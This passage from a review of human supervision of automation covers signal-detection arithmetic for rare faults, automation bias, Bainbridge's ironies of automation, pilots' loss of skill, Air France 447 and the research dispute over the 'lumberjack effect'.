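Take d' = 2, which means fairly good but imperfect evidence, and let misses and false alarms cost the same:

- If half the cases are faulty, β = 1 and ln β = 0. The catch rate is Φ(1), or about 84%.
- If 1% are faulty, β = 99 and ln β ≈ 4.6. The catch rate is Φ(1 − 2.3) = Φ(−1.3), or about 10%.

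The observer is equally alert and equally able to tell faults from normal cases whether faults are rare or make up half the cases, but sets a higher threshold for raising an alarm when they are rare. Among 10,000 cases with 100 faults, this observer catches about 10 faults, misses about 90 and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of about 95 errors. A supervisor who never raised an alarm would make 100. With the lower threshold that suits a fifty-fifty mix, the observer would catch 84 faults but raise nearly 1,600 false alarms.

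In most safety work a miss is worse than a false alarm, because a missed fault can destroy an aircraft while a false alarm may only waste a minute. The next table keeps d' = 2 and a fault rate of 1%, but gives misses progressively more weight.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 sound cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | about 160 |
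| 100 | 84 | about 1,580 |
| 1,000 | 98 | about 5,560 |

A supervisor who catches 10% of the faults is behaving sensibly only if a miss does about as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does 100 times as much harm, catching so few is a serious mistake. The supervisor should then respond to weaker signs of a fault, but this is unattractive in practice because it produces about 19 false alarms for every fault caught. An operator whose manager complains about each unnecessary stoppage has more reason than the passengers to avoid false alarms, and may set a threshold that suits the operator but harms everyone else. The same arithmetic applies to a programmer who reviews an AI agent's commands, nearly all of which are harmless.

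In this model, the supervisor knows the fault rate and the costs. In practice, supervisors have to estimate the rate from experience, and someone who misses most faults will underestimate it.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation often recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such recommendations instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer fires on a friendly aircraft because the computer labelled it hostile. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as when a pilot overlooks an engine problem that the warning system failed to flag.

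In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects experts and beginners, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. They report that experts also become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate complacency. They argue that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both.

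Automation bias may come partly from the rarity of wrong advice, not just from carelessness, which would help explain why instructions to be more careful fail to prevent it. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice in 1% of cases, and a person's own evidence that the advice is wrong has a sensitivity of 2. If overruling correct advice is as bad as accepting wrong advice, the calculation above shows that an ideal decision-maker would overrule only about one wrong recommendation in ten. Telling people to be careful changes neither the aid's error rate nor the quality of their evidence. Rarity doesn't excuse someone who never consults that evidence, though, when checking would have been quick and an error disastrous.

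### Where drivers look under partial automation

Partially automated cars steer and control their speed but require the driver to watch the road at all times. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partially automated with manual driving. With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road, the mirrors and other relevant areas, and more at everything else. The effect was about half a standard deviation (0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73) and didn't differ significantly between simulators and real roads. A test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, found no sign of it.

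The evidence on secondary tasks such as texting is weaker. Overall, drivers did slightly more of them under automation, by 0.28 standard deviations. Three simulator experiments account for most of that, with a large effect of 0.76. On real roads the effect was 0.11 and not statistically significant, and the test did suggest publication bias here. The small effect on the road may not mean much, because in most of the studies researchers monitored the drivers or restricted their phone use, and people text less with an experimenter in the car.

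Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away to relieve the boredom of supervising, but their workload data neither confirm nor refute this. Overall, mental workload was the same in both modes, although drivers responded slightly more slowly to test signals under automation. Researchers usually read slow responses as a sign of high workload, but Vasta and Biondi note that low workload may also slow people down, so the same measurement could support either side of the dispute over vigilance.

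In two of the studies, only drivers with experience of partial automation did more secondary tasks when it was on. Vasta and Biondi see this as possible over-trust, but experienced drivers have also had more time to learn how rarely the car makes a mistake, and an ideal monitor who knew this would also look less often. The studies compared drivers' gaze under automation with their gaze in manual driving, so they did not measure how much drivers needed to look when the automation was on.

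### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment that separates the three explanations would have to vary the length of the watch, the fault rate, the consequences of errors and the automation's past behaviour independently. Researchers would also need to record where people look and calculate how often an ideal monitor would look under the same conditions.

If people miss failures because their vigilance declines, they should detect a smaller share of faults as the watch goes on, even when the fault rate and the consequences of errors stay fixed and they already know both. Rest should restore their detection rate. They should also become less sensitive to faults or lapse more often, since a shift only in their threshold for reporting a fault could come from learning that faults are rare.

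If people miss faults because they are complacent, they should look less often than the ideal monitor, and the shortfall should depend on their history with the automation. Two people who face the same fault rate today should then behave differently if one of them has spent the past month with a machine that never changed. If people are only responding to the rarity of faults, they should look as often as the ideal monitor once they know the fault rate, and their detection should improve quickly when faults become more common or misses more serious.

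The 1992 experiment contained a crude version of this last test. In the final 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automated monitoring without making the participants' other tasks easier, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. Detection in the constant-reliability group improved, as expected if rarity had been lowering it. It still didn't reach the level of the variable-reliability group, which suggests that past experience with the automation had a lasting effect of its own. But 20 minutes may have been too short for participants to learn how often they now needed to step in, especially since they could learn only from the malfunctions they noticed. Without a record of where participants looked, we also can't tell how many looked straight at a displaced pointer and didn't understand what it meant.

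## What supervisors lose when they are out of the loop

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to work out what state the system is in and then control it by hand. Supervising can weaken both abilities. A person can lose track of the situation within minutes and needs minutes to catch up, while manual skill fades over months or years, and a briefing at the moment of failure won't restore it.

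### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described both losses in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators in process industries such as chemicals and power. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines an irony in her sense as a solution that makes a problem bigger, and also applies the idea to training, procedures and design.

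She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible and leaves them whatever nobody has worked out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Operators then need more skill than usual, and fewer distractions, because an abnormal process calls for unusual actions. But the automation has removed the routine work that kept them skilled.

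Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the process swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner. If the process starts to swing after he takes over, he will struggle to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own misjudged adjustments.

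Supervisors can also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. According to Bainbridge, they keep in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Operators who controlled plants manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act at once has only minimal information to go on.

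A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The computer may use more variables than a person can follow in real time, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated those decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what the operator should judge them by, which is why Bainbridge called the task impossible.

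She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. But training can't simulate faults that no one has thought of.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and examples from industry, and ran no experiment to test her argument. She overstated one point when she wrote that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Mackworth had measured a milder decline. Bainbridge's claims about current knowledge and skill have held up better, though the experiments complicate them.

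### Losing track of the present situation

Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot corrected for a gradually failing engine. The pilot was unaware of the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet. Better displays might have helped the pilot, but Endsley suspected that people lose track of what is happening even when they can see all the information.

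She and Esin Kiris tested this in an experiment published in 1995. The task was car navigation, and the automation was an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. At the five levels of automation, participants decided alone, decided with the system's advice, approved its choice, could only veto its choice, or left the decision to it entirely.

The expert system then failed, and Endsley and Kiris timed how long participants took to decide without it. They also measured situation awareness by asking participants what they had perceived and what they thought it meant.

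Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. Participants lost less awareness at levels of automation that left them more control. The loss was mainly in their understanding of the situation, and their perception of the basic facts held up. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. People who have to choose a route learn how the options differ because they must compare them, whereas they can read a recommendation and find it reasonable without making that comparison.

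The result counts against simple inattention, because people who had stopped looking should have missed the facts as well. But Endsley and Kiris reached their conclusion by ruling out alternatives. They varied how much control participants had, but did not manipulate or observe how they processed information. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists other causes of the same loss, including automation that is hard to understand and changes in workload or displays. Slower decisions are also not necessarily worse. The experiment gives good evidence that people can see the relevant information and still understand less of it, but weaker evidence of the cause.

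### Which parts of the task to keep

If passive processing causes the loss of awareness, designers might prevent it by leaving part of the task with the person. Kaber and Endsley tried to find out which part. They divided control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They then defined ten levels of automation, different from Sheridan and Verplank's ten, by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

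Thirty students played a simulation in which boxes of various colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students had to eliminate boxes before they got there, and there were always too many to get them all. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials the automation failed three times, and the student had to work manually for one minute each time. In the other two the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

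While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out their choices. When the automation failed, students who had been carrying out actions themselves recovered better. Endsley and Kaber (1999) state in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that people generally benefit most from automated implementation in normal conditions, but recover worse from failures when the computer has taken over that work. They also found that people performed worse when they generated options jointly with the computer than when either did it alone.

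The two papers probably report the same experiment. Both describe thirty participants, the same functions and a dynamic control task, and the 1997 paper cites the later one as under review. If the student participants were spread evenly across the levels, each level had only about six trials with failures.

The detailed results also support a narrower conclusion. The computer handled all implementation at seven of the ten levels of automation, but Kaber and Endsley single out only two of those seven for poor recovery. At both, students lined up targets in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think this kept the students' attention on future targets, so they neglected what was happening when the failure occurred. If they are right, the harm came from planning far ahead of the machine, and a person who gave up only the physical action might recover well enough.

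The situation awareness results are harder to reconcile with the 1995 study. Students understood the priorities and progress of their tasks better when the computer selected the option or helped select it, including under full automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute the improvement to lower workload, so in this task overload may have harmed understanding more than passivity did. But at one of these levels, automated decision making, students were also among the slowest to recover. Less involvement therefore doesn't always reduce understanding, and better understanding during normal operation doesn't guarantee a quick recovery.

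An experiment with pilots gives some support for keeping people involved in the final action. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, then either released the weapon itself or left the release to the pilot. Pilots who controlled the release responded faster on a separate monitoring task, which they always did by hand. This result concerns attention while the automation was working, not recovery from its failure. Researchers who have since pooled experiments on automation failures disagree about how general the pattern is.

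### Losing skill

In all these experiments, participants could do the task by hand, and the automation took them out of the loop only briefly. To measure lost skill, researchers need to study people who have gone without practice for much longer.

In a classic 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments until they were proficient, then had them stop flying for four months. The pilots kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls, provided they had learned it well. But they became significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and doing mental calculations.

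Airline pilots rarely go four months without flying, but they may spend most of their flying time supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

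The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On arrival, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds on autopilot, 23% when they steered by hand with computer guidance, and 15% by hand without it, but these differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble in a missed approach, the busy phase in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in the worse of the two hand-flown conditions.

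The pilots did much worse at the reasoning. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate with radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do but none still practised. Nearly all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it. Their mistakes were in keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that maintaining a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Four pilots failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

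The experimenters also introduced instrument faults after secretly switching off the system that warns of them. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. In the hardest test, every airspeed indicator gave the same wrong reading. Fifteen pilots followed the false speed until the stick shaker warned of a stall. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the others had between four and thirteen. Pilots who said they practised puzzling indications in their regular training did no better.

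Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they couldn't establish that years of automation erode reasoning and spare hand-flying. Navigating and handling failures may simply have been harder than hand-flying. They also chose an airport unfamiliar to most of the pilots, and an ordinary copilot would have pointed out some of the errors. The 1971 study strengthens the case for skill loss because it tested the same people before and after a break.

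Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. With the automation on, pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time, compared with about 7% when they flew by hand without computer guidance. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (r = 0.76). Pilots who habitually follow what the automation is doing may preserve their skills by rehearsing the reasoning even when they don't have to act on it.

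These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 16 pilots. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.8 for the first and 0.4 to 0.9 for the second. The correlations also don't show whether the wandering attention came before the loss of skill. Pilots who think about other things may lose their skills over the years, but tired or less capable pilots might both drift off and make mistakes on the same day. Researchers have begun to look for similar losses among people who rely on AI.

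### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The Airbus A330 had been cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The table is based on the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wings meet the air. Above a certain angle the wings stall, losing much of their lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

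| Time since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The copilot flying says that he has the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. He later asks his colleague several times to descend. |
| 31 s | The captain's speed display becomes correct again. |
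| 44 s | After some nose-down inputs, the angle of attack is slightly below 5 degrees, and the copilot has the roll under control. |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The copilot flying applies full thrust and raises the nose. |
| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree. The aircraft climbs to a peak of about 38,000 feet. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. |
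| About 2 min 12 s | The copilot flying lowers the nose. The speed readings become valid again and the stall warning returns. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board. |

The false speed readings on Air France Flight 447 lasted about a minute at most, and the aircraft could still fly. In the BEA's account, the accident began with the inconsistent speeds, and the crew's control inputs destabilised the flight path. They did not connect the lost airspeeds with the procedure for that failure. The copilot who wasn't flying noticed the deviation late, and the one flying did not correct it enough. The crew did not recognise the approach to the stall and never diagnosed the stall itself. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned the stall warning.

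The copilots were attending to the flight in the minutes before the disconnection. They discussed the temperature, warned the cabin crew of turbulence, adjusted the weather radar, turned slightly left, slowed down and switched on the engine de-icing. By the driving definition, they were on the loop. They understood the flight reasonably well until the failure, and then had seconds to work out what was happening from instruments that contradicted each other.

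Lack of practice may have made this harder. In the previous six months, the copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. The other copilot had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to keep his rating valid, because he had not landed an A330 since early March. The BEA's figures don't show how much of this flying was by hand, and nobody can say whether more practice would have changed the outcome.

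All three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but this was not enough. Casner's pilots similarly got no measurable benefit from practising puzzling indications. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures and not carry over to others. Their pilots did respond better to a stall warning, though, and 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first one.

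The first error on the BEA's list was in handling the controls, so the accident also fits poorly with the idea that pilots keep their hand-flying skills while their reasoning declines. The 747 pilots had flown arrivals and approaches, while the Air France copilot was at high altitude, with the flight controls in a backup mode that removed some of their normal protections. A pilot who can fly an approach by hand can't necessarily fly by hand in every condition.

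The aircraft's design also made the diagnosis harder. The stall warning stopped when incorrect control inputs had raised the angle of attack so far that the recorded speeds became invalid, and it started again when the copilot correctly lowered the nose. The probes had known weaknesses too. AVweb reports that Air France had begun modifying its aircraft two days before the accident, and that the European regulator had analysed earlier icing events and decided not to make the change mandatory.

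The captain was in the position Bainbridge had described. He had nearly 11,000 flying hours, more than either of his colleagues, but he had been out of the cockpit for almost ten minutes and had missed the climb that led to the stall. When he returned, he had two minutes and 46 seconds to work out what had happened. The aircraft was falling, its speed readings were invalid, and the stall warning stopped at about the moment he came in.

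## Whether more automation makes failures harder to recover from

In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, students recovered worse from failures at some levels of automation than at others. A higher degree of automation means that the machine does more of the task without the person. The lumberjack effect is the general claim that this improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. The name refers to felled trees, because taller ones fall harder.

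Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a computer that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. While it works, a more automated version should make surgeons faster, more accurate and less burdened. If it fails or makes a mistake, surgeons using that version should do worse than those using a less automated one.

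The claim that more automation improves routine work is hardly surprising, since organisations seldom install automation that makes it worse. The dispute is mostly about whether more automation also makes failures harder to recover from.

### The pooled experiments

Most of the evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey (2014). They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked one system as more automated than another if it did more within one of the four stages of a task, reached a later stage, or both. Manual work ranked lowest. This rule can't rank a system that does all the analysis against one that does little analysis but suggests a decision, though none of the experiments made such a comparison.

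The experiments measured very different things, such as how long people took to find a fault and how accurate their decisions were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the results as well. Two versions tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. For each experiment, they then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher score and −1 if every step goes with a lower one. If an experiment compared three versions and only the most automated one did significantly better, tau is 0.82, whether the improvement was a tenth of a second or a minute.

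| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Results with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Main task, after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no relation, 1 better |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 3 better, 5 no relation |
| Second task, after the automation broke down | 3 | 0 | 3 no relation |
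| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |

The benefit of automation during routine operation is well supported (p < 0.001), but the evidence for its harms is much thinner. Only nine experiments measured how well people did the main task after the automation broke down, and only 11 measured situation awareness. The published p-values for these two results are 0.03 and 0.05, from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Testing in both directions would roughly double them, to about 0.06 and 0.10. The workload result was not significant even by a one-tailed test. Its published p-value is 0.056, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.11.

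The experiments in the previous section don't agree with each other either. Endsley and Kiris's navigation study is one of the five in which more automation went with worse recovery. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 study has a tau very close to zero, because recovery did not get steadily worse as the level of automation increased.

Ranks also can't show how much worse recovery gets, which a designer needs to know. Suppose that a more automated version of a system saves one minute on each routine task and fails once in 1,000 tasks. It then saves 999 minutes for every failure, so it is still the better choice unless the poorer recovery does more harm than losing 999 minutes. The lumberjack effect wouldn't outweigh that saving if it caused a few minutes' confusion in a warehouse, but it would if it caused an airliner to crash.

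### Where the cost appears

Onnasch and colleagues tested whether the participants' expertise, the number of tasks or the design of the displays made the trade-off stronger or weaker. They detected no effect from any of these, but 18 experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

Onnasch and colleagues did find a difference when they looked separately at the six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. The average tau for recovery was −0.90 in these experiments, compared with −0.34 overall. Like Endsley and Kiris, they explain this by the difference between making a choice and merely accepting one. They therefore recommend that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery is a serious concern. They found no intermediate degree of automation that provides the benefits without the risk.

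This recommendation has been influential, but only two of the six experiments measured recovery from a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both. Kaber and Endsley's students understood the situation better when the computer selected the option or helped select it. Keeping people involved in the choice is a sensible precaution, but two experiments don't establish that there is a threshold.

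### Tests with nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the lumberjack effect generalizes well to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning list those four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and find little sign of the predicted pattern. More automation improved routine performance among airline pilots but worsened it among military personnel planning routes for drones. None of the four experiments showed a significant effect on recovery or situation awareness. They suspect that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If so, students' performance on a task they can learn in a few hours may not predict how trained crews behave in a plant where many processes interact.

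However, a zero in their list only means that no difference reached significance, as Endsley pointed out in a 2024 commentary. The study of drone routes had six participants, who tended to do worse with more automation when it was unreliable (p = 0.16). In another of the four studies, 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an aid that failed (p = 0.14). Endsley counts such trends as support for the lumberjack effect, while Jamieson and Skraaning count them as missing support, but the trends are too weak to justify either conclusion.

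In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also revisited their own data from four simulator studies of nuclear plant operation. Two of the studies varied the automation of procedures, the step-by-step instructions that operators follow. In the first, from 2002, routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, while performance after failures, situation awareness and workload did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that automation can help routine work without making failures harder to recover from, because most participants were engineers who worked alone and were free to ignore the software, and the reported statistics imply that there were at most 13 participants.

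The second experiment became the centre of the dispute. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning analysed how eight licensed crews performed with manual procedures and with three degrees of procedure automation. According to their later, more detailed description, each crew spent about half an hour testing the system that relieves excess pressure, which meant opening and closing 16 small valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the software could not go on to its next step. The crew were supposed to close the block valve instead. Two later disturbances brought the relief system into use again, with the same valve still stuck.

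*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) found neither the expected effect on workload nor the expected effect on performance after the failure, and situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The evidence for this rise is moderate, since the overall difference between the four conditions was borderline (p = 0.05), though a test for a steady upward trend was clearer (p = 0.01).

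The other two studies raise doubts about the idea of a degree of automation itself. In the 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Experts screened the records and found 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance did not occur. In the 1998 study, experts had sorted six scenarios by level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from logs of what the automatic devices had done, they could get almost any order, depending on whether they used activations, durations or the operators' manual interventions.

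Airlines have had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration which found that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight management computer on and off separately, and the combinations can't all be ranked from least to most automated. The lumberjack effect is hard to test or apply when nobody can say which of two arrangements is more automated.

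### Whether the nuclear experiment was a proper test

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment could not refute the lumberjack effect. Their main objection was that the valve had failed but the procedure software had kept working as designed. Because that software helps crews deal with faults, more of it might well help them deal with a broken valve. In a proper test, the software would have to become unavailable or give a wrong instruction.

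That objection is right about wrong instructions, which the experiment never tested. It is less convincing about the loss of support, because the software could not proceed once the valve stuck, and the crew had to find the solution themselves. Endsley agreed with most of the reply but rejected this part, and considered the stuck valve representative of many automation failures.

The measure of situation awareness is a bigger weakness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant parameters had been, and the researchers scored these ratings against experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. The score may therefore partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what they had missed at the time.

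Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve troubled the crews throughout the scenario, so the crews weren't recalling an isolated event. They also pointed out that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself used indirect signs of poor awareness, such as following wrong advice. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the ratings measured what operators knew when they had to act. The finding that automation improved awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect and no evidence for it.

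The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems and poorer cooperation with the software at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the ratings could reflect the operators' unfamiliarity with the software or dislike of automation. The ratings can't establish that performance suffered, but experienced operators may notice a loss of control before it affects their response times.

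With eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. In a simple comparison of two conditions, that number gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They had added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 0.94, which makes a large effect in these scenarios unlikely but doesn't exclude a small one, because power depends on the size of effect that researchers want to detect.

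Endsley also objected that each crew met a stuck valve in every scenario and can hardly have been surprised by the fourth. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the order of conditions was random and that crews still varied widely in whether and when they found the solution. Random ordering prevents one condition from benefiting more than the others from the repetition, on average, but it can't make a repeated fault unexpected. Molloy and Parasuraman had shown why single failures need separate study, but most experiments on either side of this dispute use repeated failures.

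Wickens and colleagues also complained that the experiment did not measure routine performance. It therefore can't test the whole trade-off, because nobody can tell whether the automation helped with routine work. The omission matters less for testing whether automation makes failures harder to recover from, because worse recovery at higher degrees of automation would support the lumberjack effect regardless of routine performance.

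The two sets of findings could both be true. The meta-analysis shows a tendency, of unknown size and mostly among students, to do worse after a complete breakdown. The nuclear data make a large effect unlikely for professional crews who face a plant fault while their software is otherwise sound. Endsley says that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, which a few contrary results can't refute. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the model predicts an effect of automation in general, and that its supporters should either demonstrate it in realistic settings or restate it. They have the better case, because a designer can't do much with a model if any result can be explained afterwards by the task, the display or the training.

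Endsley also cites 26 aviation accidents and incidents collected by Gawron, 58% of which she classified as involving people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases leave little doubt that experienced crews can lose track of automated systems, but they can't show that crews with less automation would have recovered better, because the collection leaves out the failures that crews handled well and the accidents that automation prevented.

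### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the stuck valve turned into a more general one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define the term either too narrowly, as a sudden, unexplained loss of an automatic function, or too broadly, as anything automation does that people didn't expect. The broad definition makes it hard for experimenters to agree on what they are testing.

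They propose three categories of automation failure. In an elementary failure, part of the automation itself stops working, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, the automation goes wrong because of something it depends on or interacts with, such as a faulty sensor. In a human-automation interaction breakdown, the design doesn't suit the people who use it, for example because it hides what mode the machine is in. They list mistakes by people and organisations separately.

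The narrow definition leaves out cases like the 737 MAX, where MCAS carried out its program but on a false sensor reading, so the failure was systemic. Faulty measurements from outside the autopilot also caused it to disconnect on flight 447. In both cases the crew had to deal with the consequences, whether or not an engineer would say the automation itself had failed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that, for operators generally, automation has failed if they lose its support or it behaves wrongly.

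Endsley objected that the categories mix causes with effects and put too much blame on operators. For example, a badly designed panel may have misled an operator who switches off the wrong system. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had only meant to help experimenters choose more realistic failures, and that their original list included poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload as causes.

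Her other objection, which is harder to answer, was that she saw no evidence that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Without such a difference, the categories would not help anyone predict recovery. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that this needs testing and said they had begun simulator studies of systemic failures. There may be a difference, because an autopilot that disconnects with an alarm alerts the crew to the problem, while one that acts on a false reading may not. In that case, how visible a failure is would matter more than its origin. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) goes further and argues that human factors specialists should mainly work on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed and the result is still unsafe.

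Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, broadens the subject by placing failures within a system of several people and machines. This is closer to how accidents happen, but it makes experiments harder to design. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the limits of the concept of automation failure as the system's boundaries expand.

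The definition also limits the 2014 meta-analysis, whose measure of recovery covers only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. If the automation gave wrong advice and people followed it, Onnasch and colleagues counted this as a loss of situation awareness. Their recovery result is therefore not direct evidence about automation that keeps running on bad information, as MCAS did. Driving research has the same gap. When Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 driving studies into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories, they found only two with a systemic failure.

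Newer experiments on nuclear procedures have dealt more with the routine side of the trade-off. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) examines workload and trust during a simulated emergency procedure. Hall and colleagues (2023) found some performance benefits from computer-based procedures that displayed plant indicators within the instructions, but not from those that also had the controls built in. If that result holds up, more automation doesn't always increase even the routine benefit.

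## Approval before each action, and how many processes one person can serve

Onnasch and colleagues recommended that people keep some role in choosing actions wherever recovery from failures is a serious concern. Management by consent, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, gives them that role. The machine proposes an action and waits until a person approves, changes or refuses it.

A person who must approve each action before the machine takes it can prevent any action that they recognize as harmful. But the machine can only work as fast as the person answers, which limits how many machines one person can supervise.

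### When pilots approve what they should refuse

In human factors, the idea goes back largely to Charles Billings, a physician who worked on flight safety at NASA. In the 1990s he placed ways of running a cockpit on a scale from direct manual control to autonomous operation, with management by consent and management by exception near the automated end. He held that pilots must stay in command, involved and informed because they remain responsible for the flight.

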